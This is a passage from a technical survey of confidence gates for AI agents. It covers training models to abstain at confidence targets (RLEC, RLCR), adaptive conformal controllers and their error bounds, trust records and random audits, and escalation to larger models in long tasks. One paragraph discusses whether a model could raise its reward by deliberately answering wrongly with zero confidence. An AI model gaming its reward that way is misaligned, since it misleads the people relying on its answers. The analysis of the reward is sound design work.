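Results also differ widely between benchmarks, which the average does not show. In the table, "shortfall" is how far selective accuracy falls below the target, in percentage points, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. "Ordinary training" rewards only right answers. At target $t$, the score is $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, averaged over the same ten targets.

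| Benchmark | Accuracy at a target of 0 | Shortfall, ordinary training | Shortfall, RLEC | Score, RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.477 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 70.5% | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.333 |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 67.6% | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.264 |
| MMLU-Pro (science) | 67.4% | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.262 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.2% | 17.5 | 15.7 | −0.016 |
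| AIME 2024 (hard mathematics) | 19.8% | 25.8 | 9.0 | 0.056 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts) | 14.2% | 29.2 | 25.9 | −0.048 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (obscure facts) | 4.8% | 38.9 | 38.1 | −0.107 |

On the last benchmark, RLEC barely changed the shortfall. On three of the eight, the score is below zero, so never answering would have scored higher. Difficulty alone does not explain this, because the model improved a lot on AIME, where it gets only a fifth of the problems right. AIME resembles the mathematics in the training data, and a failed proof or calculation may show signs of trouble that a wrongly remembered fact does not. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, almost met its targets when He and colleagues pooled all the questions, but its shortfall on SimpleQA-Verified was 36.8 points.

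He and colleagues also varied the target in steps of 0.01 on problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. The model abstained steadily more often as the target rose, with small reversals between neighbouring targets. This trend continued up to 0.95, beyond the highest target used in training. The number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of right ones, especially at low targets. These results suggest that the model had learned to adjust gradually to the target instead of switching between a few separate behaviours.

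The tests of RLEC's parts give stronger support for skipping the division than for the schedule for $b$. With the division restored, the model again abstained about equally often at every target. With $b$ fixed at 1, it also failed to distinguish between targets. With $b$ fixed at 0.5, it learned to distinguish them late in training. That version finished with a smaller pooled shortfall than the schedule did (0.8 points against 1.3) and a slightly higher score (0.222 against 0.214). The researchers chose the schedule mainly because it gave higher accuracy at a target of 0 (57.4% against 57.2%). They trained each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

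### Levels of caution in words

RLEC was, according to He and colleagues, the first successful training of a single model to follow explicit confidence targets. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (October 2026), Arora, Liu and colleagues also got one model to follow five levels of caution, but they stated the levels in words. They gave Qwen3 models instructions that ranged from always attempting an answer to being "quite careful". Each instruction had its own reward $r$ for abstaining, from 0 to 0.8, while a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0.

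On AIME problems, the most cautious instruction cut the 4B model's wrong answers from 79.1% of attempts to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. At most 20.9% of attempts can have been right under the boldest instruction, so at most 67% of the answers given under the most cautious one were right. A reward of 0.8 therefore does not necessarily produce 80% accuracy.

The training objective helps explain the difference. Arora and colleagues maximize

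$$(1-r)\log P(\text{right})+r\log\bigl(1-P(\text{wrong})\bigr).$$

Suppose the model's answers to a question are right with probability $p$, regardless of how often it answers. The model then maximizes the objective by always answering when $p$ is at least $r$, and otherwise answering with probability $(1-r)/(1-p)$. With $r$ at 0.8, it would still answer a quarter of the time when its chance of being right was only 20%, whereas a strict gate would always block the answer.

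They chose this objective because training with the ordinary one can stall. If a model abstains on nearly every attempt, all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, so there are no differences in reward to learn from. With $r$ at 0.4, the 1.7B model learned to abstain on every training question when trained with a common algorithm. With the new objective, the same model got 21% of the questions right and abstained on 58%.

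### Training the model to report its confidence

After Explicit Risk Thresholding failed, Wu and colleagues removed the target from the prompt. The model gives an answer and a confidence $\hat p$, and an external rule accepts the answer if $\hat p$ is at least $t$. To train it, they average the reward over all possible targets. With the rewards $1-t$, $-t$ and 0, and with $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is

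$$\int_0^{\hat p}(y-t)\,dt=\hat p\,y-\frac{\hat p^2}{2}.$$

The expected value is highest when $\hat p$ equals the true chance of being right. Each training example therefore rewards good decisions at every threshold, without the noise of sampling a single target.

Twice this average equals $y-(\hat p-y)^2$, a point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty for inaccurate confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already used this reward in a method called RLCR. The paper proves that a model cannot raise its expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it. An answer with probability $p$ of being right, reported honestly, has an expected reward of $p^2$, so the answer most likely to be right always has the highest expected reward. This is not true with a logarithmic penalty, under which an answer with an honestly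 reported 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, while a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

A 7B model trained with RLCR had an expected calibration error of 0.03 on reading questions like those in its training, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% for ordinary training. On six other datasets, its average calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of ordinary training but still large enough to misplace a threshold badly.

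Wu and colleagues found a similar limit. They trained their 4B model only on mathematics. On very hard math problems, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, up from 0.79 with ordinary training. On obscure facts, the AUROC was 0.70 and only 5.8% of answers were right. Their figures imply that a gate at 0.5 would let through 43% to 49% of the wrong answers.

### Choosing between a trained target and a trained score

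He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR on the same eight benchmarks, applying an external rule to RLCR's confidence. RLCR had the higher pooled score for the 4B models (0.235 against 0.214), while RLEC had the higher score for the 30B models (0.261 against 0.236). The 30B models had similar error rates at equal coverage, so neither method was clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

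The 4B models' pooled shortfall is 1.3 points for RLEC and 9.0 for RLCR, but at least part of that gap probably reflects RLCR's excessive caution at the top target rather than overconfidence. The measure counts accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing, so a model that met every target up to 0.8 and never answered at 0.9 would have a shortfall of exactly 9.0 points. RLCR has that same shortfall on four of the benchmarks.

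A trained target is more useful when no code can run between the model and the user, and it allows finer control. Models trained with RLCR always reported confidence in steps of 0.1, so moving an external threshold from 0.72 to 0.78 would change nothing. Models trained with RLEC responded to changes of 0.01 in the target. The 30B model trained with RLEC could also be made more cautious than the one trained with RLCR.

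A trained score is easier to check and correct than a trained target. The operator can apply a new threshold to an existing answer without running the model again. If the score is too high on some kind of question, the operator can recalibrate it with labelled cases. With a trained target, the operator can measure the accuracy each request produces and ask for a higher target than needed, but this has limits. The 4B model reached only 81% accuracy even when asked for 90%.

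The trained score is therefore the better default for a gate whose threshold changes often, if the operator can run an external rule and has labelled cases from the intended task. Separate models with fixed penalties are a reasonable alternative if the stakes fall into only two or three stable levels. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments, separate models responded to the penalty much more strongly than a single model did. All these results come from fairly small models, and mostly from questions with short answers that a program can check. An operator whose agent takes actions would first need a reliable way to mark those actions as right or wrong.

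## Moving the threshold as results come in

A threshold fitted to old labelled cases becomes unreliable when the cases or the agent change. An operator who learns how the agent's actions turn out can have a controller move the confidence threshold after every case, or can keep a record of results and give the agent more freedom as the record grows.

### Raising the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the standard controller, adaptive conformal inference (ACI). ACI was designed for conformal prediction sets, and it makes later sets larger when a set misses the right answer and slightly smaller when a set contains it. They tested it on the daily volatility of share prices with a tolerated miss rate of 10%. A fixed setting failed to hold that rate for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial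 crisis, while ACI's miss rate, averaged over 500 trading days at a time, strayed from 10% by no more than would be expected from chance.

The same rule can run a gate. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, write the update on the threshold itself:

$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate. For a gate, $e_t$ is 1 if the system acted incorrectly on case $t$, and 0 if it acted correctly or held the case back.

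Suppose the threshold starts at 0.80, the step is 0.05 and the tolerated error rate is 0.02. An error raises the threshold by 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049, and every other case lowers it by 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. These changes cancel out when one case in 50 is an error, which is the tolerated rate of 2%.

Adding up the updates over $T$ cases with $E$ errors gives

$$\tau_{T+1}-\tau_1=\eta\,(E-\alpha T).$$

The left side can't become large. The system acts only if the score is at or above the threshold, and no score exceeds 1, so an error can happen only while the threshold is 1 or lower. That error then raises it to at most $1+\eta(1-\alpha)$. Rearranging gives

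$$\frac{E}{T}\le\alpha+\frac{1+\eta(1-\alpha)-\tau_1}{\eta T}.$$

In the example, the last term after 1,000 cases is 0.249/50, or about 0.005, so the error rate is at most about 2.5%, or 24 errors. This bound holds for any cases and any quality of score, even if the agent is badly overconfident.

### What the bound allows

The bound counts errors as a share of all cases, including those the gate holds back, so the error rate among the agent's actions can exceed the 2% target. Suppose the 1,000 requests from the running example arrive in random order every day. When the threshold is at 0.90 or just below, the agent acts on the top and middle groups and errs on 3.7% of all requests, so the threshold tends to rise. When the threshold is above 0.90, the agent errs on 1.2%, so the threshold tends to fall. Errors average 2% if the threshold spends about a third of the time at or below 0.90. The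 agent then acts on roughly 680 of every 1,000 requests and makes 20 errors, so about 3% of its actions are wrong. An agent that acts on only 100 of the 1,000 requests and gets 20 of them wrong also meets the target.

Meeting the target doesn't require sorting the cases well either. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that prediction sets can satisfy such bounds by alternating between empty and full. Likewise, a gate could ignore confidence and let the agent act on a random 20.6% of requests. The agent would make the same 20 errors per 1,000 requests, but the gate would hold back 79% of correct decisions, compared with about 27% for the controller.

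Errors can also come in clusters. Starting from a threshold of 0.80, the agent can make five confident errors in a row before the threshold passes 1 and the gate closes. After a thousand cases without an error, the threshold would be −0.20, and the agent could then make 25 errors in a row without breaking the bound.

A floor on the threshold prevents this build-up. With a floor at 0.80, five errors in a row always close the gate, and the bound still holds because the floor can only make the gate stricter. But a ceiling can break the bound. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) explains that clipping the controller's value discards errors the controller has not yet compensated for. If the ceiling were 0.95 and the agent kept making errors at a confidence of 0.98, the gate would let them all through. The paper's method instead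 leaves the value unclipped and takes an extreme action when the value goes out of range. For a gate, that means holding every case while the threshold is above 1.

The controller also needs quick feedback on errors. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses ACI in a safety filter for robots, where feedback is almost immediate. At each step, the filter compares the state the robot's model predicted with the state inferred from its sensors. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast as its model predicted. The prediction error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle that the car hit when using the other filters.

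An agent that sends emails or pays invoices may get no such signal for weeks. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) shows that if outcomes can arrive up to $D$ rounds late, the step-size terms in an ACI guarantee grow by a factor of $D$. For the gate above, $\eta(1-\alpha)$ becomes $D\eta(1-\alpha)$. A delay of 100 cases loosens the bound after 1,000 cases from 2.5% to 12.2%, because the agent can make 100 errors before the threshold moves.

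A given delay matters less when conditions change slowly. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, divided the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. In simulations, this ratio predicted ACI's overall performance well when each error resembled the one before it, but less well for two other patterns of change.

Some errors are never observed. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that a system may lack the resources to track every pending outcome, and users may fail to report mistakes. The update treats an unreported error as a success. If users report only half the errors, the controller keeps the reported error rate near 2%, but the true rate can settle near 4%.

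### Counting errors per action

An operator usually cares about the share of actions that are wrong. *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) describes OnlineSCI, which controls this share and updates the threshold only when the system acts.

Plain ACI fails here because all its errors occur in the cases selected for action. Suppose a classifier with two labels returns prediction sets that may miss the right answer 10% of the time, and the system acts only when a set contains a single label. A set with both labels can't be wrong. If half the sets have a single label, 20% of the actions can be wrong while the overall error rate is still 10%. In a simulation with a 10% target, Humbert and colleagues found that ACI's error rate on single-label answers stayed far above the target, while OnlineSCI's approached it.

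Recomputing the threshold from past cases can fail too. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (Sale and Ramdas, 2025) shows that selection makes the new case statistically different from the cases used for calibration. Using all past cases ignores the selection, and using only those that pass the current rule is also wrong, because that rule depends on earlier selections. In a simulation, several existing methods missed their target, including one with a claimed guarantee. A stricter method uses only past cases that every earlier rule would have treated the same way as the new one. It met the target exactly, but about 18% of its prediction intervals were infinitely wide because too few cases qualified.

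OnlineSCI's bound uses the number of actions instead of the number of cases. With the earlier settings and a constant step, at most 4.5% of actions can be wrong after 200 actions, and at most 2.5% after 1,000. An agent that seldom acts therefore takes much longer to get a useful guarantee.

OnlineSCI can also shut the gate permanently, because the threshold updates only when the agent acts. If the threshold rises above every score the agent produces, the agent stops acting and the threshold stays where it is. In the running example, the highest score is 0.98, so four errors in quick succession can shut the gate for good by raising the threshold from 0.80 to about 0.996. Plain ACI would reopen the gate after about 16 held cases. Humbert and colleagues prove that any method that keeps the worst-case bound and still makes useful decisions has this risk.

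The risk is greatest when the target is too strict for the agent. Even the safest requests in the example have a 2% error rate, so the target must be above 2% for the threshold to settle. Humbert and colleagues recommend restarting a frozen gate with settings adjusted to the data so far. They also shrink the step as the number of actions $j$ grows, by default in proportion to $j^{-3/4}$, so a late cluster of errors moves the threshold less than an early one.

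### Choosing the step size

With a small step, the threshold adjusts slowly, and with a large one it jumps. The table shows the per-case rule with a tolerated rate of 0.02 and a starting threshold of 0.80.

| Step size | Rise after an error | Fall after any other case | Highest error rate over 1,000 cases | Errors in a row that close the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0049 | 0.0001 | 6.1% | 41 |
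| 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 2.5% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 2.1% | 1 |

The largest step gives the tightest bound, but a single error then stops even a sound agent for about 30 cases. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments. Under their theory, the step should be larger when the ideal setting moves faster, but an operator rarely knows how fast it moves.

Gui and colleagues explain why very tight control causes swings. Suppose a gate has a constant 2% chance of an error on each case. Over 10,000 cases it makes 200 errors on average, and the count typically varies by about 14 in either direction. The controller with a step of 0.05 allows no more than 204. To stay that close, it has to tighten after bad luck and loosen after good luck, even though the agent hasn't changed.

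They prove that a limit on the long-run deviation can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ without worsening the rate at which the method learns on stable data. A tighter limit forces extra departures from the best threshold. Their method keeps an ordinary calibrated rule and overrides it only when the error count is about to exceed the limit. A gate could do the same with an error budget of $0.02T+0.5\sqrt{T}$. That allows 250 errors in 10,000 cases, far more than a sound gate is likely to make, so the override would rarely take effect.

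Other methods adjust the step over time. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) shrinks the step while conditions look stable and allows a reset to a larger one after a suspected change. The long-run guarantee still holds if resets are rare enough and the step does not shrink too fast. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) runs several versions of ACI with different steps in parallel and favours those that have done best recently. *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (2024) removes the need to choose a step.

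A fixed, calibrated threshold with an error budget seems the better choice for a gate when the agent is stable and feedback arrives quickly, because the threshold stays the same in normal operation. A controller that adjusts the threshold after every case is more useful when conditions change often and nobody has time to recalibrate.

### Trust earned from a record

A trust value, which is based on an agent's past results, changes more slowly than a controller's threshold. An operator can use the trust value to decide which tasks the agent may do without review.

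Suppose that before the first run, every success rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, an assumption called a uniform prior. After $n$ runs without a failure, the probability that the true success rate is below $L$ is $L^{\,n+1}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% lower bound of

$$L=0.05^{1/(n+1)}.$$

Fifty clean runs give a bound of about 0.94. The cost rule from earlier turns the stakes into a required level of trust:

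| Cost of an error, in reviews | Trust needed | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 58 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 298 |

One failure in 50 runs lowers the bound from 0.94 to 0.91, and an agent with one failure needs about 472 runs to bring the bound to 0.99. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and alike, and that somebody would have noticed a failure.

Old results may no longer describe the agent or its work, so an operator may want to gradually give them less weight. One method multiplies the weight of every past result by a constant, such as 0.98, each time a new one arrives. With a constant of 0.98, the weights never add up to more than 50, so the lower bound can't exceed 0.94 however long the agent goes without a failure. A lower bound of 0.99 requires a constant of about 0.997 or higher. If an agent's behaviour can change within 50 runs, an operator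 can't justify trusting it with tasks that require 0.99 on the basis of its record alone.

When the model changes, the operator needs a new record, because the old one describes a different system. The operator can start from zero or give the old record a small weight, for example by counting 300 past runs as 10. A changed prompt, tool or inference setting may also require a reset.

Each type of action should have its own record. An agent with 280 clean chat replies and 18 clean payments would have a pooled trust value of 0.99 from 298 clean runs, but the payments alone support only 0.85. Assuncao (2026), in *Dynamic Confidence Bands per Action Type*, proposes a gate with two confidence thresholds for each action type, both recalculated from a sliding window of recent outcomes. The system acts without review above the upper threshold, requires full human review below the lower one, and asks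 for a quick check in between. An agent could become autonomous in chat while a person still reviews its external emails. A short window has the same drawback as fast forgetting, because 50 recent successes aren't enough to establish 99% reliability.

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, show that an overall error rate can meet its target while the rate on harder questions is well above it. Their method, ExAUL, uses right-or-wrong feedback on a language model's answers, such as a thumbs up or down, to learn when the model should abstain. They mixed an easier and a harder set of factual questions and set a target error rate of 10%. When a fifth of the questions were hard, 7% of GPT-5.4's answers were wrong. But across the mixes they tested, error rates were about 5–7% on the easier questions and 16–21% on the harder ones. When hard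 questions made up four-fifths of a steady mix, the overall rate rose to 13.8%.

The same problem can arise within one action type. Suppose an agent handles routine refunds correctly 99.9% of the time and disputed ones 80% of the time. It has a 74% chance of completing 298 routine refunds without an error, but that record would provide almost no information about how well it handles disputed ones. An operator should therefore record how hard each task was and require new evidence before allowing the agent to handle harder ones. Finer categories have fewer results in each, so it makes sense to separate only types that probably differ in stakes or difficulty.

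### Missing results and random audits

The gate makes the agent's record overstate its overall accuracy. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent in the running example acts on 600 requests and gets 588 right, a 98% success rate, but its accuracy over all 1,000 requests is only 90.3%. The record omits the 400 requests on which the agent was least confident, and lowering the threshold would add requests from this group. At 0.80, the agent would act on 250 more requests and get only 90% of them right.

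The missing results also hide false rejections. The gate holds back 315 correct decisions, but the operator can't see this if reviewers record only their own answers. The record therefore looks equally excellent whether the threshold is well placed or far too strict.

To estimate how often the agent would have been right on held cases, a reviewer takes a random sample of them and judges each proposed decision without carrying it out. If the reviewer audits a tenth of the held cases, each result counts ten times, a correction called inverse-probability weighting.

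In the example, auditing 40 of the 400 held requests would find about 31.5 right decisions on average. Multiplying by ten gives 315, and adding the 588 successful actions gives 903, the true total. An estimate from one day's audits would typically be off by about 2.5 percentage points, and one from ten days' audits by about 0.8. If the operator is considering lowering the threshold to 0.80, audits of the middle group alone give the most relevant evidence. Every kind of case needs some chance of an audit, because weighting cannot correct for a kind that nobody checks.

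ExAUL gets some of this evidence by drawing its threshold at random for each question. If the model answers, the feedback shows the result for every threshold at or below the answer's score. If the model abstains, the system learns only about thresholds above that score. Lee and colleagues weight each result by how likely the system was to see it. In a simulated conversation with a 10% target, the share of wrong answers fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% without abstention. Random thresholds sometimes let the agent act on doubtful cases, so auditing actions without executing them is safer when mistakes could do serious harm.

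Checking fewer outcomes makes learning slower. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a learner that sees an outcome only when it requests one. It guarantees that total extra loss grows at most as $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ in Lee and colleagues' guarantee for a learner that sees every outcome. Halving the limit on average extra loss therefore takes eight times as many cases under the first guarantee and four times as many under the second.

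Audits of completed actions can also find errors that users never report. If reviewers check a random tenth of the actions, each error they find stands for ten, so the controller should set $e_t$ to 10 instead of 1. With a step of 0.05, a single such error would raise the threshold by almost 0.5 and close the gate. A step of 0.005 reduces the increase to about 0.05, but the limit on the expected error rate over 1,000 cases rises from 2.5% to 7%. Checking fewer actions saves reviewers' time, but the operator has to wait for more cases to get the same limit.

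## Gating the steps of a long task

A long task can still be likely to fail when a gate keeps the error rate of each decision low. In the running example, a gate at 0.95 lets through decisions that are right 98% of the time. If a task takes 20 such decisions and their errors are independent, the probability that all 20 are right is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. For the whole task to succeed 95% of the time, each decision has to be right about 99.7% of the time.

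### When errors depend on each other

Correlated errors break even this calculation. Lin and colleagues give a counterexample with two steps and one coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for both, and multiplying the two gives 0.25. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds. In general, for two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$,

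$$P(\text{both right})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The 20 steps at 98% are also consistent with a wide range of task success rates, even when step confidence is perfectly calibrated. If the same 2% of tasks go wrong at every step, 98% of tasks succeed. If no task has more than one error, the errors fall on 40% of tasks (20 × 2%) and 60% succeed.

Multiplying the steps' chances of success gives the chance that the whole task succeeds if each step's chance is calculated given that all earlier steps succeeded. An operator can estimate these chances from finished tasks, but few long tasks reach the late steps without an error, so the estimates for late steps are poor. This calculation also works only if a failed step ruins the task, which is untrue of an agent that can retry.

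An operator who needs only a minimum success rate doesn't have to know how the step errors depend on each other, because the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the step error rates. An error rate of 0.25% per step therefore guarantees a success rate of at least 95% over 20 steps, and this is only slightly stricter than the rate required if errors were independent. It is difficult to prove that the error rate is this low, because being 95% sure takes about 1,200 labelled steps without an error.

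In real agents, overconfidence makes the product of step confidences too high an estimate of success on the whole task, while positive correlation between steps makes the product of true step success rates too low. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of correlation in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where they counted a step as right if it took the agent no further from its goal. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the measured success rates predicted that 49% of tasks would reach step 20 without an error, but 62% did. On chains of four unrelated questions, overconfidence mattered far more. Calibration errors of 0.16–0.20 per step grew to 0.36–0.53 for the chain.

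### Measuring confidence in the whole task

An operator can ask the agent at every step how likely the whole task is to succeed, instead of multiplying step scores. Lin and colleagues propose measuring the calibration of these estimates with trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It applies the ECE formula to the estimates from all steps, using whether the task eventually succeeds as the outcome.

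Pooling the steps can hide opposite errors. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires facts from two articles, in at most six steps. TC-ECE was 0.125, but the model's estimates were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Isotonic regression on the pooled estimates reduced TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly but had a TC-ECE of 0.248 and was overconfident at every step.

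The researchers also compared stated confidence with a simple baseline, a logistic regression that knew only the step number:

| Task and model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number | TC-ECE, stated | TC-ECE, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

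Stated confidence did not consistently predict outcomes better than the step number. In ALFWorld, the step number is informative because successful tasks end early and failing ones run to the 50-step limit. Llama's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.293, so higher confidence went with failure. The step-number baseline has an advantage in calibration because the researchers fitted it to outcomes, but recalibrating the stated confidence did not close the gap in ranking. For Gemini on HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked outcomes clearly better than the step number, which had an AUROC of 0.495 because the tasks were short and similar in length. An operator should run this comparison on the intended task before using stated confidence in a gate.

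A warning also has to come early enough. In ALFWorld, the first error came on average 35% of the way through a task for Qwen and 20% for Llama, and both models' mean confidence in the wrong action was about 0.85. In roughly 60% of these tasks, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error. Yet only 10% of Qwen's tasks and 8% of Llama's succeeded, because recovering used up the remaining steps.

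### Waiting for more evidence

During a long task, an agent can act, ask, or gather more evidence before choosing. Deciding when to stop gathering is an optimal stopping problem. Suppose an error costs as much as 20 reviews and the agent is 90% confident. Acting costs 2 reviews on average, and asking costs 1. The extra check from the running example would move the agent's confidence to 0.99 four times out of five and to 0.54 otherwise. The agent would then act in the first case and ask in the second, at an average cost of

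$$0.8\times 0.2+0.2\times 1=0.36.$$

The check is worthwhile if it uses less than 0.64 of the resources a review would. It separates the cases that need a review from those that don't, although the agent's average confidence stays at 0.90.

Waiting is more dangerous if the next step is irreversible. An agent may learn that it misread a request only when a customer replies to its email, and by then it can't take the email back. Lin and colleagues therefore favour a quantity called intervention advantage, the expected result of intervening now minus the expected result of continuing. The system should intervene when this difference outweighs the drawbacks of intervening. Suppose two tasks each have a 20% chance of failure, but one agent is about to open a file and the other is about to send an email. Intervening helps the second much more, but a threshold on failure risk alone treats them the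 same. Intervention advantage is hard to estimate, however, because logs record only what happened after the choice the system made.

The classic rule for gathering evidence is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945. Applied to a gate, with a tolerated false acceptance rate $\alpha$ and false rejection rate $\beta$, it works as follows:

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each check, multiply the ratio by the probability of that result if the decision is right, divided by its probability if the decision is wrong.
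3. Act if the ratio reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, defer if it falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise run another check.

With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 10%, the limits are 18 and about 0.105. Suppose right decisions pass a check 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time. A pass then multiplies the ratio by 3 and a failure divides it by 7. Three passes in a row bring the ratio to 27, so the agent acts. Two failures in a row bring the ratio to 0.02, so the agent defers. After one pass and one failure the ratio is 0.43, and the agent checks again. The actual error rates differ slightly from the targets because the ratio can jump past a limit.

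Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer checks on average. The proof assumes that the checks are independent and of known strength, and repeated samples from the same model do not meet that condition.

### Thresholds that fall with time

Wald's limits stay the same however long the test runs, which can waste time when cases vary in difficulty. If the ratio is still near 1 after ten checks, the checks probably reveal little about that case, and an eleventh is unlikely to help. The agent should then accept weaker evidence than it required at the start. A deadline, or a penalty for waiting that grows with time, is also a reason to accept weaker evidence as the test goes on.

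When a reviewer is available, the threshold for acting should fall no lower than the confidence at which acting and asking have equal expected loss. If an error is as bad as 20 reviews, the threshold is 0.95 at the deadline, when the agent can only act or ask. Earlier, while checking adds little to the expected loss, the agent can require more than 0.95 to act, and ask only if its confidence falls below a second cut-off that is under 0.95. The two cut-offs move towards each other and meet at 0.95 when time runs out.

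Evidence is mixed on whether people and animals lower their thresholds as they wait. In *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012) studied six people and two monkeys who judged the direction of moving dots. From the subjects' choices and response times, they inferred that the cost of waiting was constant briefly and then rose, which favours a falling threshold. In *Revisiting the Evidence for Collapsing Boundaries and Urgency Signals in Perceptual Decision-Making*, Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues (2015) compared fixed and falling thresholds on data from three types of experiment. Fixed thresholds explained the data better overall, although the result depended on details such as how much practice the subjects had.

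For language models, the best threshold need not fall or rise steadily. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyses a small model that can hand a problem to a larger one partway through its answer. The threshold here is the confidence below which the small model stops working and escalates. If the larger model is right with probability $q$, escalation costs $\gamma$ and an error costs $L$, the threshold at the last step is

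$$\tau_T=q-\frac{\gamma}{L}.$$

This is the earlier cost rule with an allowance for the larger model's own errors. In a simulation with 40 steps, $q=0.90$, $\gamma=0.15$ and $L=1$, the final threshold is 0.75. With a penalty of 0.002 per step, the best threshold before the final step starts at 0.02 and rises to 0.08, because another piece of evidence adds little penalty. If the penalty is ten times larger, the best threshold is about 1 for the first 20 steps, so the small model should hand over at once. The threshold then falls to about 0.20 near step 37 and rises again.

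The moving threshold brought little benefit in this simulation. It got 96.0% of answers right, compared with 95.8% for a constant threshold that was tuned by trial and error and used the same amount of compute. A badly chosen moving threshold, which ignored the value of future evidence, did worse than both. It escalated 68% of cases instead of 40%, used more compute and got 93.4% right. Calibration mattered more than the schedule. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases give the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model escalated less often when it needed more help.

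### Passing steps to a larger model

Shaikh also tested escalating from a small model to a larger one partway through an answer, using 257 short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark. The small model alone solved 62.3% and the larger one 80.9%. With a constant threshold, the system escalated 37% of the exercises, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer, and solved 74.7%. It generated 2% fewer tokens than the small model alone because it abandoned many answers that were going badly. A system that let the small model finish before deciding solved 75.0% but needed 41% more tokens than the small model alone. These counts treat tokens from both models as equal, although a larger model's tokens usually cost more.

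*ReDAct* checks every action in a longer task and escalates if the tokens of the small model's proposed action are too improbable on average. The tokens of the reasoning before the action gave a weaker signal, with an AUROC of 0.616 against 0.684 for the action tokens. To set the threshold, the researchers ran the small model on 100 tasks and chose the value that would have led to about five escalations per task.

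On 400 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-80B with help from Qwen3-480B at uncertain steps succeeded 79.0% of the time, about the same as the larger model alone (79.3%). The run cost \$15.40 instead of \$52.44. Help at random steps gave 76.0%. Much of the benefit therefore came from having help at all, and the 3-point difference is close to the sampling error. In MiniGrid, a set of grid puzzles, the small model succeeded 85.5% of the time alone, 93.0% with help from GPT-5.2 at random steps and 95.0% with help at uncertain steps. GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0%.

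The ALFWorld run averaged only 2.9 escalations per task instead of five. One reason is that a threshold set on the small model's solo runs does not account for how each action by the larger model changes the situations that follow, and therefore their scores. Escalations also came mostly late in ALFWorld tasks, after the small model had gone off course. If first errors come as early and with as much confidence as Lin and colleagues found, a fixed threshold on step uncertainty will often trigger escalation too late.

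Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, set the threshold using complete runs instead. Their agent runs a small model on a local device and can pass steps to a larger one in the cloud. A probe stops the small model's reasoning once its intended action seems settled, and a second threshold determines whether the action is too uncertain to carry out. The two settings interact because further reasoning can make the model more confident in a bad action, which then passes the second threshold.

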